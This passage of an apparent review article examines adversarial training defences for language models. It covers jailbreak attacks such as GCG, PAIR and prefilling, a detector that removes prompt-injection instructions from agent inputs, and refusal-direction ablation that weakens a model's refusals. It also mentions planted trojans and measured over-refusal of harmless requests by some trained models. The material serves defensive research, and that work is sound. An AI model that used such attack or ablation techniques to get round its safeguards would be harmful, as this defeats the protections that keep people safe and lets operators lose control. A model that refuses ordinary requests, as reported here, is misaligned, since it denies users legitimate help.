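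None of the three attacks was designed to get around PuRe. PuRe computes the component with a randomized method, and some of its advantage could come from this randomness disrupting the attack's search, much as voting does. PuRe also helped less on Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, while clean accuracy fell by two points. Removing the three largest components instead of one raised accuracy under attack to 13.2%.

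### FreeLB on a larger model

In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested FreeLB on Llama 3 8B, a language model more than seventy times the size of BERT-base. They attacked it with misspellings and synonym replacements on four tasks: judging whether a claim is true (FEVER), answering questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), and answering common-sense questions (CSQA and SIQA).

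| Accuracy under attack | FEVER | HotpotQA | CSQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.5% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| FreeLB | 67.3% | 43.8% | 22.1% | 65.0% |
| Component removal | 76.3% | 76.3% | 70.5% | 75.5% |

FreeLB helped a lot on two tasks and hurt on the other two. On CSQA, it raised clean accuracy from 68.1% to 74.1% but more than halved accuracy under attack. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the harm to training on continuous perturbations when the attacks make discrete changes. This may be part of the reason, but the same mismatch caused no problem on FEVER or SIQA. The researchers also kept the settings from the original FreeLB experiments, which may not suit a much larger model.

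Some of the figures are hard to interpret. The undefended model scored higher on HotpotQA under attack (51.0%) than on clean questions (44.0%), which should not happen if both tests used the same questions. FreeLB also raised clean accuracy by almost 30 points on SIQA, far more than in earlier work, so the undefended model may have been a weak baseline.

### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text are a practical target for these attacks, because someone who wants to pass off generated text as human can edit it until the detector labels it human. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, compared VAT, TAVAT and their own method, GREATER, on a detector based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. They report the percentage of attacks that succeed, but the table shows the percentage that fail, which is the closest equivalent to accuracy under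 attack. PWWS is another attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Training of the detector | TextFooler | PWWS | Average over six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.7% | 38.6% | 33.8% |
| VAT | 30.8% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| TAVAT | 6.0% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| GREATER | 93.9% | 94.1% | 87.6% |

VAT gave the detector modest protection. TAVAT made it easier to fool, although TAVAT had helped in both earlier comparisons. Neither method did much against simpler changes such as paraphrases and typing errors. Across 11 such kinds of change, the average success rate was 33.8% against the ordinary detector, 34.3% with VAT and 35.1% with TAVAT.

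GREATER also uses a step like VAT's, but only to suggest replacement words. An attacking model perturbs the embeddings of the words that seem to matter most, in the direction that most changes its own output. Its language-modelling layer then turns the perturbed embeddings into candidate words, and a filter keeps those with the same part of speech as the originals. The detector trains on the edited texts, never on the perturbed embeddings, while the attacking model keeps improving.

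The large gap between VAT and GREATER is good evidence that training on real edits can protect a detector much better than training on perturbed embeddings. It does not isolate the effect of using real words, because GREATER also trains against an attacker that adapts to the detector. That attacker still succeeded against the finished detector in 46% of cases. A detector must also avoid flagging human writing, which attack success rates do not measure. The attacks alter only machine-written texts, so a detector that labelled every text as machine-written would resist them all.

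### Perturbing whole sentences

The most favourable recent result for continuous perturbations comes from a detector of malicious instructions. Language-model agents read web pages, emails and other outside text, where someone can hide instructions to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a small network to find sentences containing such instructions and delete them before the agent reads the text.

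Their detector represents each sentence by 2,048 numbers. Half are an embedding of the sentence alone, and the other half measure how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when the sentence is removed. A fixed encoder computes these numbers, and only the small network that classifies them is trained.

The group compared two ways of preparing this network for reworded attacks. One takes a single FGSM step from a random start on the 2,048 numbers of each malicious sentence. The other uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious sentences in seven styles, without searching for the versions most likely to fool the detector. In both cases the training loss is

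(1 − α) × loss on the original sentences + α × loss on the altered sentences.

The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with an attacker that kept rewording its instructions in response to the defence. The share of tasks that the agent completed correctly under attack is equivalent to accuracy under attack. With no defence, the agent completed 65.8% of tasks without an attack and 42.1% of those under attack, and 52.5% of the attacks succeeded.

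| Training of the detector | α | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 57.6% | 49.1% | 8.0% |
| Perturbed features | 0.005 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 6.6% |
| Paraphrases | 0.005 | 57.1% | 48.8% | 6.6% |
| Perturbed features | 0.01 | 49.4% | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| Paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5% | 42.4% | 3.8% |
| Perturbed features | 0.05 | 44.0% | 35.4% | 2.1% |
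| Paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7% | 32.8% | 0.0% |

Most of the protection came from the ordinary detector, before any adversarial training. Both methods then reduced successful attacks further, with nearly the same loss of completed tasks. At α = 0.05, the agent completed fewer tasks under attack than with no defence, because the detector deleted too many harmless sentences. Using a stricter threshold for the ordinary detector did not reduce attacks as much. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 brought successful attacks down only to 7.3%.

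The results were less encouraging on AgentDyn, which has longer and more varied tasks. At α = 0.01, successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 6.9% with perturbed features and to 6.5% with paraphrases, but completion of clean tasks also fell, from 36.7% to about 25%. The altered sentences may have had little to do with most of that drop, because completion was already down to about 27% at α = 0.001, where they contribute very little to the training loss. The extra training that every adversarial version received, or chance variation on a small set of tasks, could explain the drop.

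Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbed features can protect against real rewording even if they match no possible sentence. This might work better here than with word embeddings for several reasons. A paraphrase changes many words but may move the embedding of the whole sentence only a short way, so a perturbation of the sentence's features could cover it. The perturbations were also relatively large. Each number could change by up to 25% of the average size, whereas the film-review perturbations typically moved a word by 2% of its length. And because the encoder was fixed, the network could not weaken the perturbations by enlarging the features. The experiments do not include random perturbations of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the gradient.

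## Does perturbing embeddings make large language models safer?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get a harmful answer anyway. Because of this, defence is again the main goal of adversarial training for text, after years in which most researchers used it to improve accuracy on clean text.

Attackers still have to write real text, so the gap between perturbed vectors and words matters as much as before. Researchers perturb embeddings anyway, mainly because searching for harmful prompts token by token is slow.

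### The cost of searching token by token

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes R2D2, from earlier that year, as the first adversarial training method to make large language models more robust to various attacks. R2D2 searches for tokens that make a harmful answer more likely when added to a request. Its search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), runs the model on 513 versions of the prompt at each step. With five steps per example, one adversarial prompt takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes.

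Xhonneux and colleagues replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which require ten forward and ten backward passes. By their count, a whole training run takes 234,000 passes, compared with 165.6 million for R2D2. This ratio of about 700 overstates the difference in efficiency, partly because R2D2 trained for more updates on larger batches. When timed, R2D2 took about 120 times as long per training example.

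### Training against a harmful answer

Continuous adversarial training needs two datasets. One pairs each harmful request x with a harmful answer that an attacker might want and a safe answer, which is always the same short refusal. The other contains ordinary conversations. If E(x) stands for the embeddings of the request, the inner objective is to find the perturbation r that maximises

log p(harmful answer | E(x) + r; θ), with ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i.

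The outer objective is to minimise

−½ log p(safe answer | E(x) + r; θ) + ½ log p(harmful answer | E(x) + r; θ) − log p(ordinary answer | ordinary request; θ).

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves ordinary helpfulness, since a model could satisfy the first two by refusing everything. Each training step goes as follows:

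1. Compute the gradient of the harmful answer's log-probability with respect to the embeddings of a harmful request.
2. Move every entry of r a small distance in the direction of the gradient's sign, and shorten any token's perturbation that is longer than ε.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there have been ten rounds.
4. Hold r fixed and update the weights with the three-part loss, using seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

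The second term has no lower limit because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. In early experiments, this term dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, beyond which decreasing the term further barely lowers the loss.

A variant called CAPO doesn't use the ordinary conversations. Its loss is based on the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's, and compares the trained model's ratio under attack with the original model's ratio on the unperturbed request. With the usual setting, the loss is lowest when the ratio under attack is e², or about 7.4, times the original model's. The loss rises again above this target, which discourages the model from drifting too far.

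The method builds on the 2016 text method, which also uses gradients to perturb embeddings within a Euclidean budget. The main change is that the attacker now tries to make a particular harmful answer more likely, instead of making the correct label less likely. The search also takes ten steps instead of one, and each token has its own budget, usually 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

### Results against real prompts

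Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, so each request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded before and after training. AutoDAN uses an evolutionary search to find readable prompts, and PAIR has another language model reword the request repeatedly.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
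|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over to some real prompts. Protection against PAIR was less reliable, with no gain for Phi-3 and little for Mistral. This may be because GCG only adds tokens to the harmful request, so the model can still recognise it, while PAIR changes the request itself and may move it much further than the training perturbations do. R2D2's Zephyr model had a similar weakness. It resisted GCG and AutoDAN completely, but PAIR succeeded 60% of the time.

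The perturbations were essential. When the group trained Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but no perturbations, GCG's success changed by only one request in either direction. They did not try random perturbations of the same size, so it is unclear how much the gradient mattered.

In a test on Gemma, a single large step worked at least as well as ten smaller ones, lowering GCG's success by 62.5 points compared with 52.5. On images, however, single-step training often collapsed in a way that only stronger attacks revealed. The Gemma test used only GCG, so it may have missed a similar collapse.

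They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks, which are faster, to predict the results of GCG. The reported p-value, 0.0075, is what a correlation this high would give with only four models, all versions of Gemma. An embedding attack with no size limit broke every model they trained, so the training does not protect against someone who can run the model and set its embeddings freely.

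### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would resist every attack, so Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones. The model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user asked politely. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

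Continuous training usually did better. Gemma and Mistral still answered all 40 requests, but Phi-3 answered only 65%, down from 97.5%. With CAPO, Phi-3 answered 90%.

Standard benchmarks can miss this problem. Researchers usually run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, without the chat template (the formatting that marks which text comes from the user), and a model may refuse far more often with it. With the template, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and the continuously trained Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. The other continuously trained models each refused at most 20.

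### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers. If f is the part of the network up to the perturbed layer and g is the part after it, adding a perturbation r changes the network's output from g(f(x)) to g(f(x) + r).

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect models from failures their developers had not foreseen. Inner layers represent features more abstract than words, so a small change there might trigger a failure even when nobody knows which prompt would cause it. Many inner states that these perturbations produce match no possible input, which the group regards as an advantage because the training can then cover more than the attacks developers have found.

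Their evidence for text classification is modest. They trained a DeBERTa model to detect descriptions of people being injured, perturbing the third of its 24 layers. Inner-layer perturbations improved the trade-off between clean performance and robustness to human-written examples by about 1% more than embedding perturbations did, but did not always beat random perturbations of the same size. In some experiments with Llama 2, both kinds of adversarial training strengthened a trojan, a hidden behaviour the researchers had planted in the model.

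In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) optimized the perturbations to elicit a specific harmful answer, as continuous adversarial training does. They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the positions of the user's prompt. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs. Refusal training uses the same kinds of answers without perturbations, and the method in the last column perturbs both the embeddings and the inner layers. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

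| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, but only the perturbations helped against PAIR. The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, so it does not show how much perturbing the inner layers contributed. The group still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

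On Llama 2, the method used more than 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, which is another sign that counting passes exaggerates the reduction in compute.

### A more concentrated form of refusal

Latent training may also make refusal easier to switch off for someone with access to the model's internals. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings and one trained with a perturbed fourth layer. The researchers computed a "refusal direction" u, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They removed this direction by replacing every activation x with x − (u·x)u.

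After this change, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, the original model 20.4%, and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The difference between the first two could be chance, but the embedding-trained model's advantage is convincing.

The group also found that the two most important directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless activations in the latent-trained model, 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained one. Refusal was therefore more concentrated after latent training, which would explain why removing one direction did so much damage. Latent training did help against this removal when the direction came from the original model. These results cover only one model and an untargeted version of the training, so they may not apply to the method of Sheshadri and colleagues.

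### A theory based on linear regression

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer the first theoretical explanation of why perturbing embeddings should help against changes to the input itself. They study in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Here the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, and the model must predict y for a new x without being told w.

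The model is a simplified transformer with linear attention and an embedding matrix W. Training perturbs each embedding Wxᵢ by a vector of length at most ε. At test time, an attacker changes the last M inputs themselves, each by at most ρ, much as a jailbreak might add tokens to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly, and prove that the resulting model's expected loss under attack is at most

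A × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴)/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + B,

where A and B are constants. The σ's are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

A larger embedding budget ε lowers the bound, even though the attacker changes inputs, not embeddings. Uneven singular values raise the bound. With ε = 1, the fraction is 15.1 for singular values of 2 and 0.5, but 1.42 if both are 1.25. Multiplying the two equal values by ten raises the fraction to 2.00, the same as with no perturbation. Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings to prevent a model from avoiding the effect of the perturbation in this way.

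The bound does not imply that a larger budget ε makes a model more useful. In the exact solution, raising ε while W stays fixed shrinks every prediction towards zero, as in ridge regression. A model that always predicts zero ignores its examples, so changing them does not affect its loss. A chatbot that refuses every request is robust in a similar way.

The theory suggests making the singular values more equal, so Fu and Wang added the variance of these values to the loss as a penalty. The table compares their method, ER-CAT, with ordinary continuous adversarial training (CAT). The win rate is the AlpacaEval score, the measure used to test NEFTune, adjusted for answer length.

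| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
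| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training harmed ordinary answers much more here than multiple-choice tests had indicated. It lowered every win rate by at least 14 points, and Mistral's by 75.

ER-CAT had mixed results. It left Vicuna and Mistral much more useful than CAT did, with slightly weaker protection, and gave Llama 2 better protection at almost the same win rate. On Llama 3.1, it lowered the win rate by 16 points more than CAT did, for little or no extra protection. Besides adding a new penalty, ER-CAT gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5, which alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Changing the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, and the listed results include no run without it, so the experiments only weakly support the theory.

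### Giving the hardest examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all harmful requests, so a few that remain easy to attack may have little influence. WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gives these requests more weight. It minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings whose KL divergence from equal weights is below a limit. This amounts to giving a request with loss Lᵢ a weight proportional to

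exp(Lᵢ/τ).

If two requests have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when τ = 1 and 55% when τ = 10. WARDEN can learn τ during training or calculate the best value at each step. The perturbations stay the same.

The table shows results for the calculated version. Attack success is averaged over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, again with 40 harmful requests. The average does not include PAIR, the attack against which CAT had been least reliable.

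| Model and base method | Attack success | With WARDEN | Harmless requests answered | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama 2, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

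CAPO's result on Mistral is the most impressive, since attack success fell by more than half with hardly any extra refusals. On Zephyr, much of CAPO's apparent gain may come from over-refusal. The version that learns τ had a similar problem on Llama 3, where no attack succeeded but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests.

The baselines also show how much CAT's results can vary between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Llama 2 with the public code, GCG's success rate stayed at 32.5%, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had reported a fall from 42.5% to 5%. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on four requests before retraining and nine after, but on only one against a publicly released CAT model.

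### A low-rank defence

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in latent training in two ways. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small correction to its inner activations, restricted to a few directions. They also search for perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, which omits the 25% of feed-forward neurons that seem to matter least to the attack.

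They tested this on classifiers, including one for the IMDB film reviews that Miyato and colleagues had used. Attackers added tokens to the end of each review. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with computation in trillions of operations per training step.

| Training | Clean accuracy | GCG success | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 97% | none |
| R2D2 | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
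| Perturbed embeddings | 98% | 8% | 185 |
| Perturbed inner layers | 95% | 2% | 167 |
| Low-rank defence | 98% | 15% | 140 |

The low-rank defence trains 0.0066% as many parameters as the model has. Across three models, it used 29.6% less computation than full latent training, but GCG succeeded more often against it on all three. On Qwen2.5 3B, even randomly chosen tokens succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% after full latent training.

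Removing too many neurons from the copy ruined the defence. On a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, GCG's success rate was 26% when the copy kept all its neurons, 33% when it lost a quarter and 89% when it lost half. The perturbations probably no longer worked against the full model, so training on them did little to protect it. He and colleagues did not test the method on open-ended answers, which would reveal over-refusal.

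### When fixed text does better

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from continuous training against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer an answer that ignores the hidden instruction over one that follows it. The simplest version of this training inserts the instructions with fixed templates. For the continuous version, they added ten adjustable vectors to each hidden instruction and used five or ten gradient steps to make the model more likely to obey. They tried three positions for the vectors.

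| Training | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Vectors at random positions | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Vectors at random positions | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
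| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

All six continuous versions gave strong protection compared with no training, but none matched fixed text, which shows that a continuous search can be worse than no search. More steps made the attacks less successful but also made the model less capable. These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because ten free vectors are not the same as small changes to existing embeddings, and prompt injection differs from jailbreaking.

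The test may have been too easy to reveal an advantage, because it used fixed attack templates much like those in training. Adaptive attacks on the model trained on fixed text succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues also used the same loss to train a model on real text that a language model had optimised to fool the model being trained. Attacks in the fixed test succeeded 2.3% of the time, slightly more than after training on fixed text, but adaptive attacks succeeded only 24% to 32% of the time. The fixed test alone would not have shown this large improvement. Chen and colleagues do not report adaptive attacks on the continuous versions, so those may also have been more robust than they looked. Their loss of capability is harder to justify, since the model trained on optimised text scored 46.2% on MMLU-Pro.

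A new loss, also called SecPO, further reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks, to between 7% and 12%. It compares the model's answers on text containing hidden instructions with the original model's answers on the clean text, much as VAT uses a clean prediction as its target.

The search for real text made up to 240 attempts per training example, and the whole run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. That is still a lot of computation, but it is now feasible for a model of this size. The group then reused the optimised text to train Qwen3.6-27B without a new search. On 80 agent tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% after training with fixed text and the older loss.
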